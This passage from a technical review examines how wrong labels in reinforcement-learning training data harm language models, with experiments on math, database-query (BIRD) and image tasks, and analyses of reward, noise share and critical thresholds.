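Another of their experiments helps explain why wrong labels do harm. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on only eight questions scored two points higher on MATH-500 at step 302, when its training reward levelled off, than the same model trained on 2,048 questions. If so few correct labels are enough, replacing half of a large set with wrong labels should barely lower the score, provided the wrong labels have no effect. The loss of around five points in Zhu and Kang's experiment therefore suggests that wrong labels counteract the correct ones. This inference is tentative because it applies a result from a smaller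 model to a larger one.

Rahman and colleagues link a model's tolerance of wrong labels to how quickly it learns its training questions. When trained on eight questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55. In mathematics, Llama also fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones. OpenAI's o3 model rated Llama's reasoning in mathematics as supporting its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

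One test of this explanation changed the model before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B was trained first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. It then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. Training on full reasoning without the extra mathematical text did not help at this noise share. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore comes at least partly from their earlier training, although these runs do not show whether better reasoning or more mathematical knowledge was responsible.

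### Damage after the first pass

Zhu and Kang's model trained on each wrong label several times, unlike the models in the random-flip experiments. With only wrong labels, average accuracy peaked around step 200, near the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined. With correct labels, it rose until about step 600. At a noise share of 50%, accuracy on the AIME showed signs of collapse after step 400, or about two passes.

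The reported losses therefore depend on when training stops. Zhu and Kang chose 600 steps by watching the average score on the five tests themselves and checking that no run improved significantly in the next 50 steps. At that point, the run with correct labels was near its best, but the run with wrong labels was well past its peak. A developer who tracked accuracy on a small set of reliably labeled questions could stop earlier and lose less. The training reward alone would not show the decline, because it counts every match with a wrong label as a success.

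### Fewer solvable problems and shorter answers

The model trained on wrong labels was slightly ahead of the untrained model on average at pass@1, but fell up to 6.1 points behind at larger k, where it had more attempts per question. Training on correct labels raised pass@k above all the other runs, by 4.6 to 16.6 points. The format reward also beat wrong labels. The lower scores at larger k show that the model trained on wrong labels lost correct solutions it could find before, while pass@1 alone would suggest that the training was merely useless.

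Answers also became shorter as the noise share rose, by 5.2 to 23.9% compared with those of the model trained on correct labels. On the AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign that noise discourages long chains of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that many common mistakes come from shortcuts, such as stopping after the first of two cases, so rewarding the mistaken answer also rewards the short solution that leads to it.

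During training, the run with wrong labels earned 149% more reward than the run with correct labels. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong labels are mistakes the model already tends to make, so it earns rewards for repeating them. It then becomes more confident in these mistakes and explores fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to produce the correct answer.

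This account is consistent with the arithmetic of a single GRPO step, the decline in pass@k, and the drop in accuracy after the first pass. The high reward is weaker evidence, because it follows from how the labels were chosen. If the model gives the correct answer in 20% of its rollouts and the majority answer in 50%, using the majority answer as the label makes the reward two and a half times as high as using the correct one, even before any training. That is about the difference Zhu and Kang observed.

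Rahman and colleagues' experiment supports this reading. Their training rewards fell as the noise share rose, because on many of their questions the model gave the wrong label less often than the correct answer. Wrong labels therefore do not always produce a high training reward. A better test of the loop would track how often the model gives each wrong label during training, and whether its correct answers to the same questions disappear.

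## Human annotation errors: training models to write database queries

The wrong labels in the mathematics experiments were the model's own mistakes, which the experimenters had collected on purpose. Zhu and Kang tested whether ordinary human errors do similar damage in Text2SQL, the task of translating a question into a database query. They trained five models on 600 human-written examples, once on the published version and once on a version they had corrected by hand. Every model was less accurate after training on the published version, by between 5.7 and 12.1 percentage points.

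### How a query earns a reward

SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from tables. Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset in which each item has a question in English, a database and a human-written reference query in SQL. Many items also have a note with background knowledge, for example that "sodium-free" means a sodium value of 0. The model receives everything except the reference query, and it can run trial queries before it submits a final one.

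The verifier runs the submitted query and the reference query on the same database. The reward is 1 if the results match, 0 if they differ, and −1 if the rollout lacks the tags that mark the final answer. Comparing results instead of query text makes sense because many queries can answer the same question.

Two queries can also return the same result by chance. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a question about how much a customer spends on an average book order. A query that averaged the prices of single books got the reward because each of the customer's orders happened to contain only one book. While training Kimi-K2.6, Zhu and Choi ran a program that searches for databases on which two queries give different results. It found such a database for 32.8% of the rewarded queries. Some of these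 databases may be unlike any real one, so the share of harmful false positives could be lower.

### A wrong reference query

One BIRD item requires a query that counts the male users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. Zhu and Choi changed the annotator's query in two places.

| Part of the query | Annotator's version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | `COUNT(TweetID)` | `COUNT(DISTINCT UserID)` |
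| Which tweets it includes | `Likes > 10` | `Likes > 1000` |

The annotator used the wrong threshold and counted tweets instead of people. Suppose three men posted tweets with over 1,000 likes, one of them posted two such tweets and the others one each, and men posted 40 tweets with more than 10 likes. The right answer is 3, but the reference query returns 40. A model given the question will rarely use a threshold of 10, so all its rollouts probably fail and the item gives no update. If the annotator had only left out DISTINCT, the reference query would return 4, and a query with the same mistake would earn the reward instead of a correct one.

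A model can learn to repeat this kind of careless error. After training on uncorrected data, one of Zhu and Choi's models used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Many reference queries also leave out DISTINCT, so the omission can work much like a trigger word. Some of the model's failures may come from habits it had before this training, so the count alone does not measure the effect of the labels.

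Other labels can be matched with almost no work. If the reference query returns no rows, any query that returns no rows earns full reward, including one whose WHERE condition is always false.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) sort the errors in such datasets into four kinds: the query does not do what the question asks, the annotator misread the database, the annotator misunderstood the subject, or the question is ambiguous. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the annotator used the figure for K-12, which includes kindergarten. These errors are easy to miss because a faulty query usually runs and returns a plausible result. They remained in BIRD even though its creators had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review.

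### Error rates in BIRD

Four checks give the clearest evidence of annotation errors. Two cover Mini-Dev, a test set of 498 distinct items. A team called Arcwise corrected the set before Jin and Zhu re-examined it.

| Part of BIRD | Who checked it | Items | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, random sample | Zhu and Kang | 600 | 62% |
| Training set, random sample | Zhu and Choi | about 2,500 | 61.1% |
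| Mini-Dev | Arcwise | 498 | 32.3% |
| Mini-Dev | Jin and Zhu | 498 | 52.8% |

Other reviews found different error rates. Jin and Zhu cite 49% for the finance questions, while Zhu and Choi cite a partial check that found errors in 18.2% of a group of training items. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a three-stage, 15-day review of BIRD's development set that corrected 412 items, which is 27% of the set if the review covered all 1,534.

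Much of the spread comes from how thoroughly the reviewers checked and what they counted as an error. Jin and Zhu started with an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3, that could query the database up to 30 times per item. Two of the researchers then checked every item it flagged, and human experts searched further items for the same patterns. In Zhu and Choi's audit, an expert examined each item against a checklist before reading the agent's report, and a second expert checked the result. The agent caught 85.7% of the errors that Arcwise found in Mini-Dev, but only 24.5% of those in Zhu and Choi's training sample. Zhu and Choi's audit probably applied a stricter standard, with rules on ties, duplicates and missing values that a less strict reviewer might not enforce.

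The 61.1% also counts items with faults outside the reference query, whereas a noise share counts only wrong reference answers. Zhu and Choi corrected the reference query in 52.1% of items, the question in 26.2% and the background note in 18.2%, with some overlap, so about 9% of items had faults only outside the query. They required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, since a faulty query that returns the right result does not affect the reward.

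### Training on the original and corrected items

For the training experiment, one researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item in the sample of 600, and a second checked it. They repeated this until the correction passed, and a third researcher settled disagreements. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 items in all.

They then trained Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters, on each version. All runs used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and made ten passes through the data. Training updated only a small set of added parameters.

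Zhu and Kang plot the individual scores and give the range of losses as 5.7 to 12.1 points, or about 28 to 60 of the 498 test questions. The standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 3.2 points, so the smallest loss alone could be due to chance. All five models lost accuracy, which is better evidence, although they shared the same training items and test questions. The straight line from the mathematics experiments gives a loss of six points at a noise share of 62%, which is close to the smallest loss here and half the largest. PGFC, a method for correcting noisy rewards, did not reliably recover the loss.

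Zhu and Kang stopped training when the reward levelled off, to avoid tuning the length of training on the test set. But as in the mathematics experiments, the reward would not have shown a decline in test performance, so the models trained on the original items may have performed better earlier in training.

Zhu and Choi saw such a decline when they trained Qwen3-235B on BIRD's original training set of about 9,000 items. The reward kept rising while accuracy on corrected test questions fell. Training on their 2,500 audited items instead raised the model's score by 11 points on a fully corrected Mini-Dev and by 16 on a version with corrected queries but the original questions and notes. The gains were 12 and 14 points on two versions of Spider2, a harder collection of database questions, so the original set's larger size did not make up for its errors. An earlier version of the paper put the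 advantage at 8.2 to 13.9 points, so its exact size is uncertain.

Faulty matching of results seems to have done less harm than faulty labels. According to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Kimi-K2.6 scored 88.6% after training on the audited items alone. It scored 91.4%, or 2.8 points more, when training also reduced the reward for queries that matched by luck and penalised answers that did not work through the background notes.

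### Errors in the test labels

A comparison of training labels needs a reliable test, because a model trained on human errors may get credit for repeating them. Let e be the share of test questions with wrong labels. Let Δ be the lead of the model trained on corrected data on the other questions, and let δ be how much more often the model trained on the original data reproduces the wrong test labels. Then

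measured gap = (1 − e)·Δ − e·δ

If Arcwise's error rate of 32.3% is right and the true lead over the model trained on the original data is 10 points, the measured gap is 6.8 points when neither model ever reproduces a wrong label. If the model trained on the original data reproduces wrong labels 20 points more often than the other model, the measured gap shrinks to 0.3 points, which hides almost all the damage. A model could plausibly learn to reproduce wrong test labels in BIRD, because the training and test items come from the same project and contain similar mistakes.

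Zhu and Kang therefore tested their models on Arcwise's version of Mini-Dev, which corrects 161 of the 498 items. Two of the researchers inspected and accepted the corrections. But Jin and Zhu's error rate of 52.8% corresponds to about 263 faulty items, so roughly a hundred probably remained. By the formula, these errors would be more likely to make the measured loss too small than too large.

Wrong test labels can also change which system looks best. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions from the development set and reran 16 published systems on them. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and the rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32. Each question was worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores could easily change places.

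Developers who use noisy questions to decide when to stop training face the same problem. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhu and Choi report that using the original validation labels to choose a checkpoint of Qwen3-235B led to the one from step 30, which scored 77.3% on the corrected Mini-Dev. Using corrected validation labels led to the one from step 290, which scored 85.9%. The choice of validation labels made about as much difference as the choice of training labels.

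### What else the corrections changed

The comparison of original and corrected items does not isolate the effect of wrong reference queries, because the researchers also rewrote unclear questions and wrong notes. The two groups of models were therefore trained on partly different prompts. The training configuration also lists 588 corrected items and 600 original ones, presumably because some questions had no answer in the database.

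The corrected queries were also more complex. In Zhu and Choi's larger sample, correction raised the average number of subqueries per query from 0.09 to 0.26, and the average number of aggregations, such as sums and counts, from 0.62 to 0.80. Models trained on the corrected items therefore learned from harder queries, which could explain part of their advantage.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned the correctors' conventions, such as returning every tied row. Zhu and Choi's group had worked on both the training items and the corrected test. But Zhu and Kang used test corrections made by Arcwise, and the gains on Spider2 also count against this explanation. Spider2 is not a clean test either, since Jin and Zhu found errors in 62.8% of the 121 reference queries they could examine in one version of it.

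The experiment used a single sample of 600 items and one share of errors, so it cannot show how the loss grows with that share or whether BIRD would be harmless with 10% errors. Zhu and Kang also did not control the type of error. The wrong threshold in the tweet example should matter much less than the missing DISTINCT, but an item with either error counts as one faulty item. Training on the same questions while putting back one type of error at a time would show which errors cause the loss.

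### Many valid answers and one recorded reply

An ambiguous database question may have two defensible queries, but BIRD records only one. Requests for recommendations have many more valid answers. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied film requests on Reddit. An average of 5.3 people replied to each request, and 88% of the suggested titles were each named by only one person. They call this disagreement legitimate variation rather than annotation error.

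A common training method, Rank-GRPO, uses one person's reply as the label for each training example. The model writes eight lists of 20 titles, and a title earns a reward only if that person named it. Li and colleagues calculated that the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in advantages for films, 79% for music and 66% for books. In 55% of the comparisons between film lists, all eight lists earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those comparisons. That share fell to 12.4% when a title counted if anyone had suggested it.

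The ReMaRk method rewards titles from any of the replies and draws every request equally often. It needed 25 to 53% as many steps to match the score the usual method reached after 2,000. At 2,000 steps, its recall (the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list) was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher. For a model with 2 billion parameters, drawing requests equally often contributed about 0.2 points of the gain, and rewarding titles from any reply contributed 1.4.

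Much of this lead disappeared with longer training. When Li and colleagues trained until neither method was still improving, ReMaRk led by 0.1 points for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and by 0.8 for the model with 4 billion. Using one reply at a time as the label mostly slowed learning, as random flips do when J is positive. This is probably because each request comes up again later with another person's reply as its label, so each suggested title has a chance to earn a reward. BIRD's reference queries, by contrast, stay the same on every pass, so a valid query that follows the other reading of an ambiguous question fails whenever its result differs from the reference query's.

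## Wrong answers the model can produce and wrong answers it cannot

A model is likely to forget DISTINCT in a database query, as the annotator of the question about popular tweets did, but unlikely to repeat that annotator's wrong threshold of 10 likes. A label whose only error is the missing DISTINCT would therefore be active, and one with the wrong threshold would be inactive, although both add equally to the noise share. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each kind of wrong label, at noise shares from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the model still finished 11 points above its starting score in mathematics when the wrong labels were inactive, but 3 points below it when they were active.

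### Activity depends on the number of attempts

A wrong label can affect an update only if at least one rollout in the group matches it. If the model gives an answer with probability a, the answer appears in a group of G rollouts with probability

1 − (1 − a)^G

An answer with a probability of 5% appears in 34% of groups of 8 sampled answers and 56% of groups of 16. Over five passes through the data with groups of 8, it appears at least once 87% of the time. So "never produces" means "does not produce within some number of attempts", and the same label can be inactive in one training run and active in another. A label can also become active during a run, because training changes which answers the model gives.

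Rahman and colleagues picked each wrong label from 96 sampled answers. A wrong label that came up twice in those 96 would appear in only about 15% of their groups of eight rollouts. But their training sampled each question about 124 times, so at least one rollout would very likely match it.

A larger group is more likely to include a rare wrong answer that matches the label, but each match then counts for less within its group. The combined effect is the sum of the matching rollouts' advantages divided by the group size, averaged over all possible groups, including those without a match. For an answer with a probability of 5%, this average is 0.12 in groups of 8 and 0.16 in groups of 16, so doubling the group size strengthens the pull towards the wrong label by about a third. The calculation is the same for a rare correct answer to a hard question with a correct label, so larger groups also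 strengthen learning from rare successes. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between group size and correlated errors as a question nobody has studied yet.

### Youden's index for one wrong label

Youden's index J subtracts the reward rate of wrong rollouts from that of correct ones, and correct rollouts never earn a reward if a question has one right answer and its label is wrong. Let s be the fraction of wrong rollouts that match the label. Then

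J = 0 − s = −s

In the earlier example with eight rollouts, s is 0.5 for the label 15, 0.25 for the label 9 and 0 for the label 31.

In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is J/σ(p). With a wrong label, the rewarded share of all rollouts is p·s, where p is the share of wrong rollouts, so the gap is

−s / √(p·s·(1 − p·s))

For a model that is right half the time, the average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong answers is +2 with a right label. With a wrong label, this gap is −1.15 if half of the model's wrong answers match the label (s = 0.5) and −0.32 if 5% do (s = 0.05). Matches are ten times rarer in the second case, but the push toward wrong answers is less than four times weaker, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that also shrinks as s falls. These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight,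 a rare label has less influence because most groups contain no match.

The theory groups all wrong answers together, but a wrong label reinforces only the wrong answer that matches it. The training algorithm processes a question with an active wrong label, such as 15, just like an ordinary question whose answer is 15.

### Averaging over a dataset

Suppose that a share ρ of the questions have wrong labels and that the model is equally accurate on these and on the clean ones. Of all correct rollouts, the share 1 − ρ belongs to clean questions and earns a reward. Of all wrong rollouts, the share ρ belongs to mislabelled questions, and a fraction s of those earns one. Subtracting gives

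J = (1 − ρ) − ρ·s = 1 − ρ(1 + s)

which reaches zero at ρ = 1/(1 + s). Here s is an average over the mislabelled questions, with inactive labels counting as 0.

| Fraction of wrong rollouts that match, s | J at 30% noise | J at 50% noise | J at 90% noise | Noise share at which J = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all inactive) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.13 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 67% |
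| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 50% |

The last row also applies when an experimenter inverts the rewards for whole questions, because every wrong rollout on those questions then earns a reward. This helps explain why training failed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on half of their questions, but did not fail when Zhu and Kang used 50% wrong labels. A single wrong label rarely matches every mistake the model makes, so J was probably still positive in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

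Some evidence suggests that s can be small. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the model's majority answers as labels. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong rollouts seldom agreed with a wrong majority. Even if all the faulty rewards fell on the 63% of questions with wrong labels, they would affect only 0.08 / 0.63, or about 13%, of the rollouts on those questions. So s was at most 0.13, and by the formula J would stay positive up to a noise share of at least 88%. The model's wrong answers must have varied widely. A model that tended to repeat one mistake on each question would have a much larger s.

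The biggest simplification in this calculation is that what the model learns on one question transfers fully to the others, so a push towards correct answers on one question cancels an equal push away from them on another. Without any transfer, the model would improve on the clean questions and get worse on those with active wrong labels, whatever the value of ρ, so the average would be meaningless. The formula also averages J and ignores σ. If we average the gap J/σ instead, for a model that is right half the time, the zero point falls from 67% to 63% at s = 0.5 and from 95% to 86% at s = 0.05.

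The result also depends on the assumption that the model is equally accurate on clean and mislabelled questions. Wrong labels are often on hard questions, where the model is less accurate. Suppose half the labels are wrong, s is 0.5, and the model solves 60% of the clean questions but 20% of the mislabelled ones. Then 75% of correct rollouts and 33% of wrong ones earn a reward. J is 0.42 instead of 0.25, because wrong labels do less damage on questions the model could not have solved anyway.

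J for the training questions also does not fully predict test scores. Some of the Qwen models that Rahman and colleagues trained improved even when nearly all labels were wrong and active, where J should be negative. They may have improved because they learned to present their answers better.

### Scores with active and inactive labels

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 questions with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and a small KL penalty. They averaged its accuracy over six tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8%.

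| Noise share | Wrong labels among 800 questions | Average with inactive labels | Average with active labels | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 6.3 |
| 30% | 240 | 38.7% | 37.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 400 | 36.1% | 35.5% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 560 | 36.8% | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 720 | 36.2% | 21.7% | 14.5 |

Inactive labels did less harm than active ones at every noise share, but the gap was under two points at 30%, 50% and 70%. The gap was large at 90%, where training with active labels lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 52.6% to 43.0%.

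With active labels, the average fell by only 3.2 points between 10% and 70% noise and then by 13.3 points between 70% and 90%, whereas Zhu and Kang found a nearly straight decline. If the second drop marks the point where J turns negative, the formula gives a value of s between 0.11 and 0.43. That range is plausible, but the drop could have other causes.

The series starts at 10% noise, and the paper's appendix contains neither a run with only correct labels nor a control trained on the clean questions alone. The best substitute for a clean run is the one with 10% inactive labels, which scored 44.5%. Runs with active labels scored 6.3 points lower than that at 10% noise, 9.0 lower at 50% and 22.8 lower at 90%. Zhu and Kang, who compared against a real clean run, measured a loss of only 1.5 points at 10% noise.

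Some of the 6.3 points may be chance. The two AIME exams are small but make up a third of the average. Training on this small dataset also seems to have been sensitive to details. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that replaces suspect labels with the model's own majority answers, halving one threshold lowered the average from 41.9% to 35.4% at the same noise share. Differences of a few points between rows of the table therefore mean little.

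Three more comparisons, all with half the labels wrong, make the direction of the effect more certain. The columns on other subjects are averages over ARC-c (school science), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a range of academic subjects).

| Training run at 50% noise | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
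| Qwen3-4B-Base, 800 questions | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 4,000 questions | 40.5% | 37.8% | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.8% | 40.5% | 54.8% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.2% | 38.1% | 31.6% | 25.1% |

The gap in mathematics is about six points for both of the larger models, so the 0.6-point gap in the main series looks unusually small. The effect also appears in the Llama model, so it is not limited to the Qwen family, though this version of Llama had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

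### Results outside mathematics

Active labels also did more harm than inactive ones in subjects that the training questions did not cover. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.7% on the three other tests before training. After training with active labels, it averaged 56.8%, 52.6%, 49.1%, 46.7% and 25.8% as the noise share rose from 10% to 90%. With inactive labels, it averaged 54.7% at 70% noise and 51.8% at 90%.

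Training on mathematics probably produced these gains by teaching the model to state a choice clearly. They are too large to come from new knowledge of science. The untrained model scored 14.1% on GPQA-diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would give 25%, so many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. At 90% noise, the model trained with active labels scored 12.6% on the same test, so it seems to have lost the ability to state a choice clearly or never gained it.

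That is puzzling, because in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, wrong labels alone seem to have taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to present its answers. The collapsed model's outputs would show whether it had stopped giving answers or was giving wrong ones.

### The cost of inactive labels

An inactive label should only waste its question. The model learns from the remaining share of questions, 1 − ρ, so with the same number of questions per step, it should need about twice as many steps at 50% noise and ten times as many at 90%.

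In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, wrong labels seem to have done more harm than the loss of clean questions alone would explain. Raising the noise from 10% to 30% reduced the number of clean questions from 720 to 560, and the average score fell by 5.8 points. Raising it from 30% to 90% reduced the number from 560 to 80, but the average fell by only another 2.5 points. If a shortage of clean questions caused the loss, the average should fall little at first and faster as they run out. The run with 4,000 questions also had 2,000 clean ones, nearly three times as many as the run with 800 questions and 10% noise, yet it scored 4.0 points lower.

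Other research also suggests that a shortage of questions should hardly matter for a Qwen model. Rahman and colleagues found that their Qwen models reached nearly the same accuracy in mathematics with any number of training questions from 8 to 2,048. Llama models needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully, so they might lose more accuracy if most of the labels in a small dataset were inactive.

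However, Rahman and colleagues repeated their few questions to fill every training step with 64. In a dataset with 90% inactive labels, nine of every ten questions in a step give no learning signal. A model can therefore have enough different questions and still get too few useful updates before training ends.

The KL penalty could add to the damage, because it pulls the model back towards its starting point even when all rewards in a group are equal. At 90% noise, only a tenth of the questions provide useful signal, but the penalty applies to all of them. Its weight in this experiment was only 0.001, so its effect is uncertain.

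Some labels may also have become active during training. Training with random integers as labels left Zhu and Kang's model far worse than it was before training, so rare accidental matches might do a lot of damage.

A control trained on only the clean questions would help separate these explanations. If it did better than the full set after the same number of steps, the inactive labels were either wasting places in training or doing harm. If it still did better after the same number of useful groups, waste alone could not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues trained on a random selection of the questions at 50% noise. With inactive labels, this raised the mathematics average by 1.9 points and lowered the average on the other subjects by 2.2. But a random selection keeps the same proportion of wrong labels, so it cannot serve as that control.

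### Early correctness coherence

Yang and colleagues tracked the majority answer to each question during training. With half the labels wrong, the majority answer at first became correct more often on both mislabelled and clean questions. They call this "early correctness coherence". Later in training, the majority answer was correct less often on mislabelled questions than on clean ones.

With active labels, the share of correct majority answers rose above 60% on both kinds of question and then levelled off. With inactive labels, it rose from about 50% to over 70%. A question with an inactive label gives the model no reward to learn from, so any improvement there has to come from training on the other questions. The rise is therefore direct evidence that learning transfers between questions, which is an assumption behind the averaged formula for J.

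Transfer probably favours correct answers because they depend on methods that work for many problems. A model that learns to check for a second solution on clean questions will also find more second solutions on mislabelled ones. But the wrong answer 15 is useful on only one question. The model can still learn that answer after enough passes, which fits the later decline.

Yang and colleagues treat the first five passes as the early phase. The decline in Zhu and Kang's experiment began sooner, after one or two passes. The turning points are not directly comparable, because Zhu and Kang tracked test scores instead of answers to the training questions.

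### The critical noise share

Yang and colleagues also derive a noise share above which the early improvement should not happen. For a mislabelled question, they follow the quantity

L = log( probability of the correct answer / probability of the wrong label )

Training on clean questions raises L through transfer, and training on wrong labels lowers it. In their model, the average change per step is proportional to

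γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where G_c is the average size of the advantages on clean questions and G_n the average size on mislabelled ones. The factor γ measures transfer. It compares the change in the model's parameters that would make the correct answer to a clean question more likely with the change that would do the same for a mislabelled question. If the two changes point in similar directions, γ is positive. Setting the expression to zero gives the critical share

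ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Below ρ_c the correct answer gains on the wrong label, and above it the wrong label wins.

For a numerical example, take the group of eight rollouts with four correct answers. Under the right label, 12, every advantage has a size of 1, so G_c = 1. Under the wrong label 15, the average size is 0.87. If γ is 0.5, then

ρ_c = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.87) = 0.37

so the wrong labels would win at noise shares above 37%. A label that the model produces only 5% of the time has a much smaller average advantage, about 0.23 over all groups of eight, and the critical share rises to 68%. As G_n approaches zero for inactive labels, ρ_c approaches 100%.

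This formula gives the zero point 1/(1 + s) from the calculation with J when transfer is full (γ = 1) and G_n = s · G_c.

The proof assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, that the learning rate is small, and that there are enough rollouts for the measured advantages to be close to their averages. It also leaves out clipping and treats γ, G_c and G_n as constant, so it applies only to early training. The first assumption excludes labels like those of Zhu and Kang, who used majority answers that the model usually gave more often than the correct one. With such labels, the correct answer might still gain during early training, but it would have to overtake the wrong label first.

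Yang and colleagues support their assumptions with two observations, neither of which tests them directly. The model was more often correct on clean questions than on mislabelled ones, but this compares different questions, whereas the proof requires a comparison of two answers to the same question. The model's accuracy on mislabelled questions also rose early in training, but that is the result the theorem is supposed to predict, not one of its assumptions.

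Their extension to training with a KL penalty is also doubtful. In that extension, the critical share is lower whenever the starting model prefers the correct answer to the wrong label. But if the starting model is also the reference, the penalty has no effect at the start of training, when the two models are still identical. If the wrong label then became more likely, the penalty would counteract that change.

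A more basic problem is that the formula can give wrong labels too much weight. The harmful term, ρG_n, grows with the number of mislabelled questions, yet a wrong label of 15 on one question does little to promote a wrong label of 7 on another. The formula in effect treats wrong lessons as transferring between questions at full strength, while it discounts correct ones by γ. If each mistake is specific to its question, the true critical share should be higher than ρ_c. The formula is more realistic when many wrong labels come from the same slip, as when annotators repeatedly leave out DISTINCT, because each of those labels then rewards a habit that also produces answers matching the others.

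## Wrong labels in models that read images

When a model has to locate a button on a screen, a randomly misplaced label usually marks a spot where the model would never click. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, trained four image-reading models on such labels. With half the labels wrong, the models improved 45 to 63% as much as they did with clean labels. With every label wrong, three of the four finished within a point of their starting scores.

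### How an image task produces a reward

The training step is the same as for text, except that the prompt includes an image. In fine-grained classification, the model picks one of several similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and a rollout earns a reward if it names the class on the label. In GUI grounding (GUI stands for graphical user interface), the model sees a screenshot with an instruction and answers with the coordinates (x, y) of a point to click. The label is a box around the right element, and the reward is

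1 if x₁ < x < x₂ and y₁ < y < y₂, and 0 otherwise

*POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) describes a model trained this way and lists this precise reward as one of the task's advantages, but the reward is only as accurate as the box.

In classification, the damage from a random wrong label depends on the number of classes. If there are k classes and the experimenter draws the wrong label at random, a wrong rollout matches it with an average probability of 1/(k − 1), whatever mistakes the model tends to make. This probability is s in the formula J = 1 − ρ(1 + s), so J reaches zero when the share of wrong labels, ρ, is (k − 1)/k. That share is 50% for yes-or-no questions, 75% for four options and 97% for 37 classes.

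Human annotators confuse two similar cat breeds more often than a cat and a beagle, and a model is likely to confuse the same two breeds. Human errors should therefore be active more often than random ones, so an experiment with random labels probably understates the harm that human errors do.

In GUI grounding, the size of the box matters instead. A 100-by-40-pixel button covers about 0.2% of a 1,920-by-1,080 screen. If an experimenter moves the button's box to a random place, about one wrong click in 500 lands inside it. A model that clicks in the wrong place 30% of the time would have about a 2% chance of hitting the moved box at least once in 32 attempts, so nearly all such labels are inactive.

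Real errors in this field include misaligned boxes and ambiguous instructions. *OmegaUse* (2026) found substantial noise, including these errors, in nearly 40% of the 1.66 million examples it pooled from six public datasets. Many of the labels come automatically from a page's HTML or from accessibility trees (the descriptions of a screen that software provides for screen readers), and the page may display an element slightly away from its recorded position. *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions generic instructions that name only a "PushButton", and the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) reports quality problems in about 23.3% of instructions.

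A slightly misaligned box still rewards some correct clicks. If the box for a button 100 pixels wide sits 30 pixels too far to the right, a click in the middle of the button still earns the reward. If it sits 60 pixels too far, that click fails, and a click just past the button's right edge succeeds. A model trained on many labels with the same offset could learn to click too far to the right everywhere, much as a model can learn to leave DISTINCT out of database queries.

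Two methods with similar names, NoisyGRPO and NoisyRollout, add noise to the images on purpose and do not study wrong labels.

### Plain GRPO at each noise share

For GUI grounding, Xu and colleagues trained on 500 examples from ScreenSpot, a collection of screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs, and tested on 500 others. They corrupted a label by moving its box to a random place that did not overlap the original. For classification, they used Pets37, which has 37 breeds of cats and dogs, with four training images per breed. They corrupted these labels by replacing the correct breed with a random other one.

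The runs for both tasks used GRPO with eight rollouts per image. The GUI runs made four passes through the data with a KL penalty, and the classification runs made 24 passes with no KL penalty. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Noise share | GUI grounding | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
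| 40% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 60% | 75.8% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

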